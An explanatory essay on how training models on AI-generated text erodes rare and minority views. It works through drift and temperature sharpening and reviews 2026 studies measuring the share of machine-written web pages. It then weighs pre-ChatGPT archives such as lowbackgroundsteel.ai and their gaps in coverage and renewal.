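# Preserving Human-Written Data Against Contamination by AI Text

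## How rare values disappear when models train on model text

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word, and they write by repeating that prediction. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Models now write a growing share of the text on the web, so a developer who gathers web text to train a new model also gathers the output of older ones. Training successive models on data that includes earlier models' output is called recursive training.

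The best-known effect of training models on model text is that content that was rare in the first collection tends to drop out over repeated rounds, while common content tends to survive. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed several ways to protect human writing against this: archives of text from before ChatGPT, rules for keeping human text in every training round, software that detects or marks machine writing, paid collection of new writing, and changes to the way models learn. Most of these proposals aim to keep models good on average. Whether they also protect the moral views and ways of life of small groups depends on how rare content gets lost.

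### Where the model text comes from

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large corpus, mostly from the web. The pre-training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first version to 15 trillion in the third, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. The second stage, post-training, uses far less data, consisting of instructions, demonstrations of good answers, and people's judgments about which of two answers they prefer. Most of what a model is able to produce comes from pre-training, but what it produces by default depends heavily on post-training.

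Model text enters training data at both stages. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes the ordinary route. A model produces a draft, a person decides what to publish, ranking and moderation systems influence what stays visible, and some of the result ends up in a later model's training data. Usually nobody labels it. Undeclared model text in a corpus meant to record what people wrote is contamination. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that some developers also add model text on purpose, because it is cheap and they can make it to order. Model text can also enter through the annotation work behind post-training, since workers can ask a model to write or label examples for them.

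Human-origin text, by contrast, is text that a person composed and that no language model wrote or rewrote. A lot of current writing falls between the two categories. Suppose a woman writes an account of how her village divides an inheritance, in her second language, and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. The custom and the judgment about it are hers, but many of the sentences are now the model's. Under any definition, discarding this text loses a view that may exist nowhere else in writing, while keeping it also lets in the model's phrasing.

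Minority value content is text that expresses moral views, priorities or customs that few people hold, or that belong to a group that writes little of the available text. Millions of people may share a custom but write only a handful of web pages about it, and a model learns from those pages. Both kinds of content are in the tail of the distribution of text, which is the statistical term for its rare part.

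How fast the tail shrinks depends partly on whether developers keep the old data. Under the replace regime, they discard it in each round and train only on the latest model's output. Under accumulate, they keep everything and add the new model text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that for linear models, which are simple enough to allow exact proofs, average error grows with every round under replace but stays below a fixed bound under accumulate. This result does not establish what happens to any particular rare view.

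Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and brought it to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They define early collapse as the stage when a model begins to lose information about the tail, and late collapse as the stage when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The output drifted towards passages that the first model would have given a high probability, but it also contained some errors that the first model would never have made. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, there was only minor degradation. They also say that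 low-probability events often matter to marginalized groups, so fairness depends on a model's ability to represent them, though they did not test this. Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is in realistic conditions, but Schaeffer and colleagues, who think much of the alarm is overstated, still consider the loss of tails a real threat.

### Losing a view by chance

Suppose that 1% of the documents a model writes on some subject express a particular view, and that a developer draws 100 of them at random to train the next model. The probability that none of the 100 expresses the view is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If these documents replace the earlier training data, the view is then lost permanently, because the next model has no example of it to learn from. With 1,000 documents, the probability falls to 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

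Riis gives the general formula for the chance that a word disappears, (1 − p)^M, where p is the word's frequency and M is the number of words in the new batch, and notes that the process is the same as genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a finite population. Under drift, the expected share of a rare form stays the same from one round to the next. A view at 1% gains in some runs and loses in others, but on average it is still at 1% after the next round. Rare forms are vulnerable because their share is already close to zero, and a form that reaches zero cannot come back. The size of the random swings depends on the sample and on how much of the corpus the developer replaces. If a fraction α is replaced with new text, the variance of the new share is α²p(1 − p)/M, so replacing half of the corpus instead of all of it cuts the variance to a quarter.

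This happens slowly when samples are large. Seddik and colleagues worked out the rate for a simple language model trained only on its predecessor's output. If diversity is measured as the probability that two random draws from the model differ, its expected value is multiplied by (1 − 1/n) each round, where n is the sample size. Ten rounds remove about 10% of the diversity when n = 100 and about 1% when n = 1,000. If the process runs forever, only one option remains, and each option's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A view that starts with a 10% share therefore has a 10% chance of replacing all the others and a 90% chance of disappearing.

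In a web-scale corpus, chance removes only extremely rare content. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A view that appears in one document per million would turn up in about 15,000 of them, so the probability of missing it entirely is practically zero.

This is only somewhat reassuring, because Seddik and colleagues define n as the number of samples for one context, not the size of the whole corpus. They note that when there are many contexts, each one gets few samples. For a question about a particular community's mourning customs, n is the number of texts that deal with those customs. If there are 200, a view that appears in 1% of them goes missing with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. Post-training sets are also small enough for rare views to be lost this way.

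### Losing a view by sharpening

A larger sample can keep rare values from disappearing by chance, but it does not reduce sharpening, the other mechanism, in which a model's output over-represents what was already common.

The most obvious source of sharpening is a setting called temperature. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that picks the word can adjust those probabilities first. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values make the output more predictable, which many users want. At 0.8, the program raises each probability, and therefore the odds of one word against another, to the power 1.25.

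Take a view that 10% of the training text expresses, against an alternative with 90%. The odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Raised to the power 1.25 they become 0.064, which corresponds to a share of 6.0%. Now train a new model on that output, let it reproduce the new shares perfectly, and sample from it at 0.8 again: the view falls to 3.1%, and in a third round to 1.4%. The same calculation for other starting shares gives:

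| Share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.7% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

This calculation does not depend on sample size. Sharpening lowers a minority view's expected share every round, whereas drift leaves it unchanged. Smaller groups also lose a larger fraction of their share. In the first round, the 30% view loses about a seventh of its share, the 10% view two fifths, and the 1% view two thirds.

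The example is simplified. Temperature acts on single words, and a moral view seldom depends on one word, so the real rate could be slower or faster. The table also assumes that model text replaces human text in each round of training; keeping human text in the mix pulls the shares of rare views back up. But temperature is only one of several things that tilt output toward what is already common. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely words, for example those that make up the last 5% of probability. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their experiment included sharpening as well as the chance effects their theory focuses on.

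People also do some of the sharpening when they choose what to publish, which Riis calls selection. Computer code and mathematical proofs can be tested for correctness, and selection may then preserve valuable structure. For open-ended prose, he writes, selection may reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favour. Essays that defend an unpopular custom can be rejected at this stage even if a model writes them at the proper rate.

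The two mechanisms also reinforce each other. In the table, three rounds of sharpening reduce the 1% view to roughly 0.013%. A sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly have included the view at the start, but after those three rounds, a sample of the same size has about a 28% chance of missing it.

No one in this literature seems to have tracked moral views through repeated training on model text, but Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked grammar. They had two models of 7 billion parameters write 50,000 passages per round, at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling, and trained the model for each new round on the previous batch. They then sorted 50 sentence constructions into four groups by frequency. After ten rounds of unfiltered training with one of the models, LLaMA-2, the rarest group kept 32% of its original diversity and the most common kept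 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was the priest who objected", which speakers use to mark a contrast, were among the first to disappear. With 50,000 passages, chance alone should cause very little loss of a construction that occurs in even one passage per thousand. So sharpening probably did much of the damage, together with the built-in learning biases that Guo and colleagues emphasise. A moral view can survive the loss of a construction because it can be expressed in plainer sentences, but the result does show that rarer forms lose more diversity in real models, as expected.

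### The biography experiment

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on social groups. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 short, human-written professional biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of training on synthetic biographies.

The synthetic biographies came from two methods. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, which made up about half of the average text. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch. The rounds also ran in two ways. In the recursive regime, each round continued from the previous round's model. In the iterative regime, each round started from the same original model, and only the synthetic data changed.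 Both regimes discarded the earlier synthetic data, so both are forms of replace. Control runs trained repeatedly on the human biographies.

To measure bias, they gave the model a human-written biography it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the true profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The equal opportunity gap for a profession is the difference between the shares of men's and women's biographies that the model classifies correctly. They combined the 28 gaps using a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

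The table gives the overall gap in percentage points, with the MMLU score after the slash. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies.

| Round | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
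| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | |

In the recursive seeded regime, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while MMLU scores barely changed. After five rounds the gap was 19.4. The contrast is even clearer in the iterative seeded regime, where the gap was 17.5 after one round and MMLU scores had not fallen.

The average includes some very large changes. Only about 9% of the nurses' biographies in the test data are about men, which makes male nurses about as rare there as the 10% view in the worked example. At round 0, the model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female ones. After five recursive seeded rounds, the difference was 43 points. Among attorneys, women were at a disadvantage, which grew from 21 points to 49. Some other gaps shrank, and the one for fashion models changed direction twice, so the model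 did not move steadily towards stereotype in every profession.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness degrades before ordinary measures of quality do, but their evidence is mixed. They point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, kept improving while the gap grew. However, they computed it on each round's own training data, and model text gets easier to predict as it becomes more uniform, so the improvement is weak evidence of quality. MMLU scores did fall only later, but they fell almost as far in the control runs, to 34.6 after five trainings on human text, compared with 33.8 at the same point in the recursive seeded regime. Most of that decline seems to come from repeated training on only biographies.

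The few-shot column fits the thesis least well, because the gap between men and women rose to 18.8 and then fell nearly to where it began. By then the model scored 24.6 on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give, and its accuracy on professions had also dropped. A model that fails men and women equally often has a small gap, so the late fall may not reflect a recovery. The gap alone is therefore a poor guide once a model performs badly overall.

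The tables also list single values without error bars, and in the iterative seeded regime the gap moved by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, so a rise of 2.7 points after one round could be noise on its own. The finding is credible because the gap stayed above its starting value in all twenty rounds with synthetic text, over the four settings, and below it in all four further rounds on human text, which served as the control. The model was tiny by current standards, though, and the subject was gender and occupation in English, so nobody has yet shown the same effect for moral views.

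### Four questions for a defence

Even so, the experiment illustrates why average quality is a poor test of whether a defence protects minorities, partly because rare data contribute so little to the average. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on the rare part alone. If the tail makes up 1% of the data and a model starts out equally good on everything, doubling its error on the tail raises its average error by only 1%. A developer who watches only the average will mistake that for a rounding difference or miss it because the model improved elsewhere. A defence can therefore keep the average steady for ten rounds while the model loses the views of a small community.

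So a defence for minorities needs a different examination, and four questions cover most of it.

Coverage means whether a corpus includes any minority content. A corpus of entirely human-written text can still contain nothing from a group whose members rarely write online, and keeping model text out of it does not correct that omission.

Retention concerns whether a defence removes the data it should protect. Many defences select data using some standard of what good data looks like. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study what happens when that standard comes from an incomplete sample, as it does when hospitals or banks cannot pool their records. The selection keeps whatever resembles the local sample and removes rare material that matters elsewhere. They prove that such selection speeds up collapse. A filter can also mistake a person's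 writing for machine-made text. If these false positives fall mostly on one group, the filter removes that group's views from the corpus.

Passing both of these tests doesn't guarantee that the trained model will ever voice the view. Reproduction therefore measures whether the model still expresses the minority view, and at roughly the right rate. This needs a separate check because sharpening can lead a model that has correctly learned a 10% view to give it only 6% of its answers. Complete disappearance is too lax a criterion, since a view that survives in one answer out of ten thousand is still too rare to be of much use to the people who hold it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses a more practical criterion, the probability that a rare category falls below a set fraction of its original share within a given number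 of rounds.

Finally, renewal concerns whether new or changed values enter the collection later. Communities argue, convert, migrate and change their minds, and a collection that stops in 2022 contains none of their later conclusions. Shumailov and colleagues wrote, about training data in general, that developers need both access to the original data and a continuing supply of new data that models did not generate. This is harder for a small group, because its members produce little new text in any year, and a growing part of that text may have passed through a model before anyone collects it.

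## How much human text is left on the web: measurements from 2026

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, guessed that AI models would write 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Three research groups have since measured far lower shares of 24%, 10% and 35%. These differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

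*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These estimates come from 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text used to pre-train language models.

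*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the same archive. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI writing, compared with 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues worked with the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled English pages that the archive had just saved for the first time, taking at most one page per site. By mid-2025, their detector classified about 35% of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

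### New pages and all pages

The 24% and the 10% describe the stock, meaning everything on the web at one moment, including pages unchanged since 2009. Both 35% figures describe something closer to the flow of new material. Model text's share of the stock lags behind its share of the flow, often by years. If models start writing half of all new pages, and new pages replace a fifth of the old ones every year, model text makes up 10% of the stock after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three, even though its share of new pages stays the same.

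The AI share of all text online (the stock) can rise quickly while the AI share of new text (the flow) stays flat, and this may be happening with articles. The firm Graphite, whose count Axios covered, found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two have been roughly equal since. The stock matters to a developer who trains on a whole snapshot of the web, while the flow matters more for renewing the supply of human text.

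The two Pew figures are compatible. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if roughly a quarter of the sampled pages were newer than ChatGPT and 35% of those were flagged, the overall share would be about 10%. But the 35% is weaker evidence than the 10%. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. Publishing software often adds the dates automatically, so blogs and news articles are probably over-represented.

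The two groups' matching figure of 35% is also partly a coincidence. Bestvater and colleagues averaged over everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when hardly anyone published model text. Dolezal and colleagues report the level reached by mid-2025. If the share of model text among new pages rose from near zero to 35%, the average over the whole period should be lower, unless the share kept rising after mid-2025 or dated pages contain more model text than others.

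The limit of one page per site also gives small sites far more weight than they have in a crawl, since a newspaper with a million pages counts as much as a new shop with five. Small sites contain more model text, so this probably raises the figure.

### Old pages as a check on the detector

All three groups relied on detectors, which miss some model text and flag some human text. If a share p of pages really contains model text, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the share it flags is ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

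p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a detector catches 72% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones. If it flags 20% of all pages, the implied true share of model text is 23%. If it flags 5%, the implied share is only 0.7%, because about nine in ten flags are mistakes. An uncorrected count can therefore be too low or, when model text is rare, far too high.

To estimate the false positive rate, f, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was almost no model text, so practically every flag was a false positive. They had set their main detector, an open model called Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written test documents. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, so using it to clean a corpus could remove many human-written pages. The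 errors clustered within sites, so page templates may have triggered them. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

The controls stop in 2021, so they can't show whether a rise in flagged pages by 2026 means that models wrote more of them or that the detector has become worse at recognising human writing, which may itself have changed. Visokay and colleagues assume that error rates shifted once, after the control period, and then stayed constant. Reasonable variants of their statistical model under that assumption give between 22.3% and 24.2% for August 2026. Assuming no shift gives 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot where the false-positive rate could drift from one snapshot to the next, the figure fell anywhere between 9% and 22%, and the data did not show which approach was better. The published interval of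 22.9% to 24.4% is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

### Two counts of the same archive

None of this explains why two groups that sampled Common Crawl a month apart got 24% and 10%. The gap is wider when only English pages are compared. Bestvater and colleagues' 10% already covers only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate for those pages is 32.8%, up from 24% overall.

Correcting for detector errors explains little of the difference. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their 10% estimate, but if their detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the corrected figure would be about 13%.

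The choice of which pages to count matters more. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other clutter and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up about 58% of Common Crawl's captures. Model text is also more common on long pages, appearing on 30.2% of those with 300 words or more and 15.2% of those under 150 words. Even if the discarded pages contained no model text, including them would lower the English figure only to about 19%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They treat this as consistent with the Pew result, but Pew's 10% is below that range.

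A difference in detection threshold may explain the rest of the gap. Both groups used Open Pangram, but on pages from before ChatGPT it flagged about 1% in one study and 4.5% in the other. A threshold that flags fewer human pages usually misses more machine-written ones. Nobody has tested whether this explains the whole remaining gap, so the range of plausible estimates for English pages is still wide.

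### Where the model text is

The studies agree better on where model text is concentrated than on how much there is. These are the estimates by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026:

| Group of pages | Share containing model text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
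| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Bestvater and colleagues found the same order among English pages, at lower levels: around 10% on .com, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

The last two rows concern PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised for ranking search results. A site's score is high when many other high-scoring sites link to it. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by this score. The top tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. The pattern remains when the tiers are given the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

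The two lowest tiers account for 78.8% of the growth in model text since December 2021, mostly because they hold 70.5% of the pages. The share of model text also rose more in these tiers, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the others.

The figures by language are less certain. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-written texts in a non-English test set, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the researchers had no test data. The estimate for pages without English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the statistical model. The estimate for English was higher in every version of the model, and the gap grew in every version that allowed machine-written text to increase over time. The 17% figure is an average over many languages, so it can't be used as an estimate for any one of them, such as Welsh or Quechua.

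A web crawl also misses much of what people write. It can't reach pages behind a login, apps, or sites that block crawlers, and the 500-character minimum removes most individual posts and comments. Model text may be more common in some of those places. The Straits Times' *AI writes almost half of LinkedIn posts despite slop crackdown* reports that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, estimated that models wrote about 40% of recent LinkedIn posts. GPTZero sampled posts seen by users of its browser extension, and LinkedIn had the highest share of the platforms it examined, so the figure is a poor guide to social media in general.

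### What the machine-written pages contain

Dolezal and colleagues also compared the content of pages with and without model text. They used a program that converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and then compared pages in pairs. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.070 for pages with model text and 0.053 for the others, a difference of 33%. Months with more model text also had more similar pages overall. The average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high for pages with model text.

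Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but their measurement does not establish this, because a similarity score of this kind depends heavily on subject. For example, two advertisements for roof repairs resemble each other no matter who wrote them. If people use models mainly for product pages and how-to guides, those pages will be alike even if nobody's moral views have changed. Showing that views have narrowed would require comparing human-written and machine-written pages on the same question.

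The study found no significant evidence that factual accuracy or stylistic diversity had fallen. Fifty people checked factual claims taken from the pages, and the error rate did not rise with the share of model text. To measure stylistic diversity, the researchers compared how many three-character sequences the pages had in common. Pages were slightly more similar in months with more model text (a correlation of 0.24), but with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest loss of stylistic variety. In the researchers' survey, 83% of American respondents leaned towards the view that individual writing styles are disappearing, which the data neither confirm nor refute.

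### Communities on small sites

None of these studies measured text expressing minority values, so any conclusion about it is an inference from where AI text was found.

Village history societies and immigrants' associations usually publish on small sites that few others link to, and model text is now most common on such sites. A developer who wants clean data might favour widely linked sites, where the share of model text is less than half as high. That would reduce contamination, but the corpus would lose much of what members of these communities write, while keeping what universities and newspapers write about them.

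A community's share of web pages can shrink even if its members keep writing all their own pages. For example, imagine a custom described on 200 human-written pages, two of which defend an unusual version of it. Adding 76 machine-written pages that all repeat the standard account would make model text 27.5% of the total and reduce the unusual version's share from 1% to 0.7%, before any model is trained on the pages.

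The problem may be less severe than this. Most of the small sites Visokay and colleagues give as examples are businesses, and .org pages contain half as much model text as .com pages, so the growth may come largely from shops and marketing, with little change on community sites. Communities that write in other languages may also be less affected so far, although the detectors are least reliable in those languages.

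The counts also include text that a person wrote and a model edited. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a test set of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model. Dolezal and colleagues point out that models can help people with limited fluency or literacy take part online, so some of the flagged pages on small sites may be like the village woman's account of inheritance. To find out how common that is, someone would have to take a list of a community's own sites and ask the people who run them how they write.

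## Archives of text from before ChatGPT: lowbackgroundsteel.ai and its sources

A web page saved in 2019 can't contain anything ChatGPT wrote. Visokay and colleagues relied on this when they tested their detectors on old snapshots, and developers can do the same by training only on text from before a fixed date. John Graham-Cumming, who was chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare until March 2025, keeps a public list of suitable collections at lowbackgroundsteel.ai. He set up the site in 2023 and publicized it more widely with a blog post, *Low-background Steel* (2025). The site links to text, images and video that other people collected before generated content became widespread in 2022, and readers can suggest additions.

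The collections differ a lot in how useful they are for training. One is a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Another is Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of more than 70,000 books, most old enough to be out of copyright in the United States. The Arctic Code Vault is a copy of public software projects that the code-hosting company GitHub made in February 2020 and stored on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. Programs and their documentation contain little about how their authors think people should live, so the vault is of little use for teaching a model values.

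The list also includes wordfreq, a database of how often people use particular words, which contains no text that a model could learn from. According to 404 Media, it drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit in more than 40 languages. The data end in 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in 2024 that it would no longer be updated, in a note reproduced in Tesio's *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. Speer's first reason was that nobody has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. As an example, Speer cites Philip Shapira's observation that ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" made the word roughly ten times as frequent.

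Speer's other reasons would still apply even if a test could perfectly identify machine writing. Reddit had stopped publishing its archives and begun to sell them, and X, formerly Twitter, no longer made its raw data available. People had also become wary of anyone who collects their writing, since most such collection now serves to train generative AI, and Speer did not want to do work that resembled it. Anyone recording how a small community writes today will face the same costs and suspicion.

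Mark Graham directs the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated web pages, which has no cutoff date. His team keeps saving new pages, including AI-written ones, and users who want only older text can select pages by date. Lab News' *Lab Babble* reports that the archive has passed a trillion pages and calls it the digital equivalent of low-background steel, though the comparison fits only the pages from before AI models became common. A collection that closed in 2022 is easier to trust, but one that is still open can include new human writing as well as new AI text.

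### The comparison with steel

Low-background steel is steel with very little radioactivity. Steelmakers use oxygen from the air, so after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, new steel contained traces of fallout (13abc, *Moment of Science*, 2026). Those traces interfere with Geiger counters, medical imagers and other sensitive instruments, so instrument makers looked for older steel, much of it in sunken ships. In *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, Pant (2025) credits Graham-Cumming with applying the idea to text from before ChatGPT.

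The comparison with low-background steel works well for the way contamination spreads. Steelworks that had nothing to do with bombs still used contaminated air, just as developers who never add model text on purpose still collect it from the web. The comparison works less well for supply, because a laboratory that cuts plates from a wreck leaves less steel for others, while many developers can copy the same Wikipedia file. Old text is scarce only when nobody saved it or its owner restricts access.

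The two also differ in what happens over time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests above ground, and background radiation began to fall. Radioactive material also decays. Lead-210, for instance, has a half-life of 22 years, according to the Wikipedia article *Low-background steel*, so only about 3% of it is left after 110 years. New steel eventually became good enough for most purposes. Atwell writes in *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* that even for very sensitive experiments, researchers no longer search for wrecks, because they can combine carefully chosen materials, shielding, underground sites and systems that reject unwanted signals.

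Nothing comparable has happened with text. No treaty limits the publication of model text, and a machine-written page remains machine-written however old it gets. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of such pages has grown faster since early 2025 than it did before. New web text therefore differs more from the archives every year, and there is no foreseeable date after which developers could again use it without sorting it.

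Human-written text is hard to separate from AI text because detectors can only estimate which is which, whereas a Geiger counter can measure radiation from steel directly. Archives avoid this problem by selecting text by date, which works only if the date is reliable. The date on which the Internet Archive or Common Crawl saved a page is reliable because the saved copy can't include anything written later. The date printed on a live page is much weaker evidence, because a publisher can rewrite an old article with a chatbot without changing the date.

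A cutoff date is better at retaining minority writing than most ways of cleaning a corpus, because nobody has to judge whether a text looks human. A 2019 essay by someone writing in a second language passes as easily as a professor's. Within the period it covers, a dated archive loses almost no minority content to the cutoff itself.

An archive that stops at ChatGPT's release leaves out everything people have written since. In the Pew study, 35% of pages dated after the release showed signs of model text. If that figure is roughly right for new pages in general, a developer who discards them all loses nearly two human-written pages for every machine-written one.

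The most important difference here is that human-written texts, unlike steel plates, are not interchangeable. Any clean plate works equally well for a Geiger counter, but ten million clean pages about football cannot replace 200 lost texts about one community's mourning customs.

### Machine text from before 2022

Older text contains very little chatbot-style writing. Language models could already write fluent paragraphs in 2019, but few people had access to them, and the stronger of Visokay and colleagues' detectors flagged almost none of the old pages they gave it.

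Text from before ChatGPT can still include machine translation, because free translation services had already been in wide use for more than a decade. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from the pre-ChatGPT web and grouped those that were translations of one another. Sentences available in many languages were worse translations than sentences available in only two. The poor quality suggested that machines had done the work, since publishers who pay human translators seldom order a dozen languages at once.

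About 57% of the sentences belonged to groups with three or more languages. This figure covers only sentences for which the researchers had found at least one translation, though it is sometimes quoted as a share of the whole web. The finding about languages with little text online is more relevant here. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation accounts for most of the translated material in those languages and a large fraction of all their web text.

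Much of the text that appeared in many languages was translated from shallow English articles, such as advice on getting colleagues to take you more seriously or tips for new boat owners. Thompson and colleagues suspect that publishers produced these articles to earn advertising money and translated them in bulk to earn more.

A translated advice column contains an outsider's view in the community's language, whereas the village woman's account of inheritance contained the community's view in a model's phrasing. A developer who counts words in that language will think the corpus covers its speakers, when much of it records what an English-speaking content company thought would attract clicks.

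Wikipedia has had related problems. Its edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language with around 20 million speakers, has more than six million articles, more than the German or French edition. Nearly all of them were generated by Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson that fills sentence templates with facts from databases about species and places. The bot's use is public, and the articles may be useful, but they don't record how Cebuano speakers think. If people had written 1,000 articles about local customs for that edition, they would make up about one article in 6,000.

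In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that a teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots edition of Wikipedia by respelling English and looking up words in a dictionary. This text is human-origin by the definition used here, and no detector or cutoff date would exclude it. Scots speakers noticed the problem at once when they looked. Volunteers then began to correct and delete the articles, but a copy saved before 2020 would still contain them.

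So the cutoff works well for English but less well for small languages, where developers have less human text and need it more. A sensible check would be to have speakers of each language read a random sample of its text before anyone calls the corpus clean.

### Who the archives leave out

The main weakness of this defence is coverage, because even a perfectly clean archive contains only what somebody wrote down and somebody else saved. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a large web corpus is not necessarily diverse, because some people write online much more than others. They cited surveys which found that about two thirds of American Reddit users were men and a similar share were between 18 and 29 years old, while women and girls made up 9% to 15% of Wikipedia editors.

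The collections in Graham-Cumming's list have other gaps. Project Gutenberg mostly offers books that are out of copyright, so its typical book is about a century old, and its accounts of colonised peoples are more likely to be by missionaries or officials than by the people described. Wikipedia requires published sources, which excludes customs passed on only by word of mouth, however many people follow them. wordfreq covered more than 40 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak.

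A larger archive is less likely to miss a rare view by chance, but it can't include a view that nobody wrote down.

On the other hand, old archives hold some minority content that has since vanished from the live web. The Pew Research Center found in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The sites of small associations seem especially likely to disappear, since they often depend on one volunteer who pays for the hosting. When that person moves away or dies, an old crawl may hold the only remaining copy of a discussion among a few dozen people. A developer who gathers only today's web would miss this human-written text.

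### Values that changed after the cutoff

The other main weakness of these archives is that their text goes out of date, a problem Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". They observe that social movements deliberately change language, introducing new terms and rejecting old ones to make others see an injustice. A model learns from text written before the change, and retraining a large model is expensive, so products based on it keep using the older terms and the assumptions behind them. Because many people read what these products write, this reinforces the older understanding.

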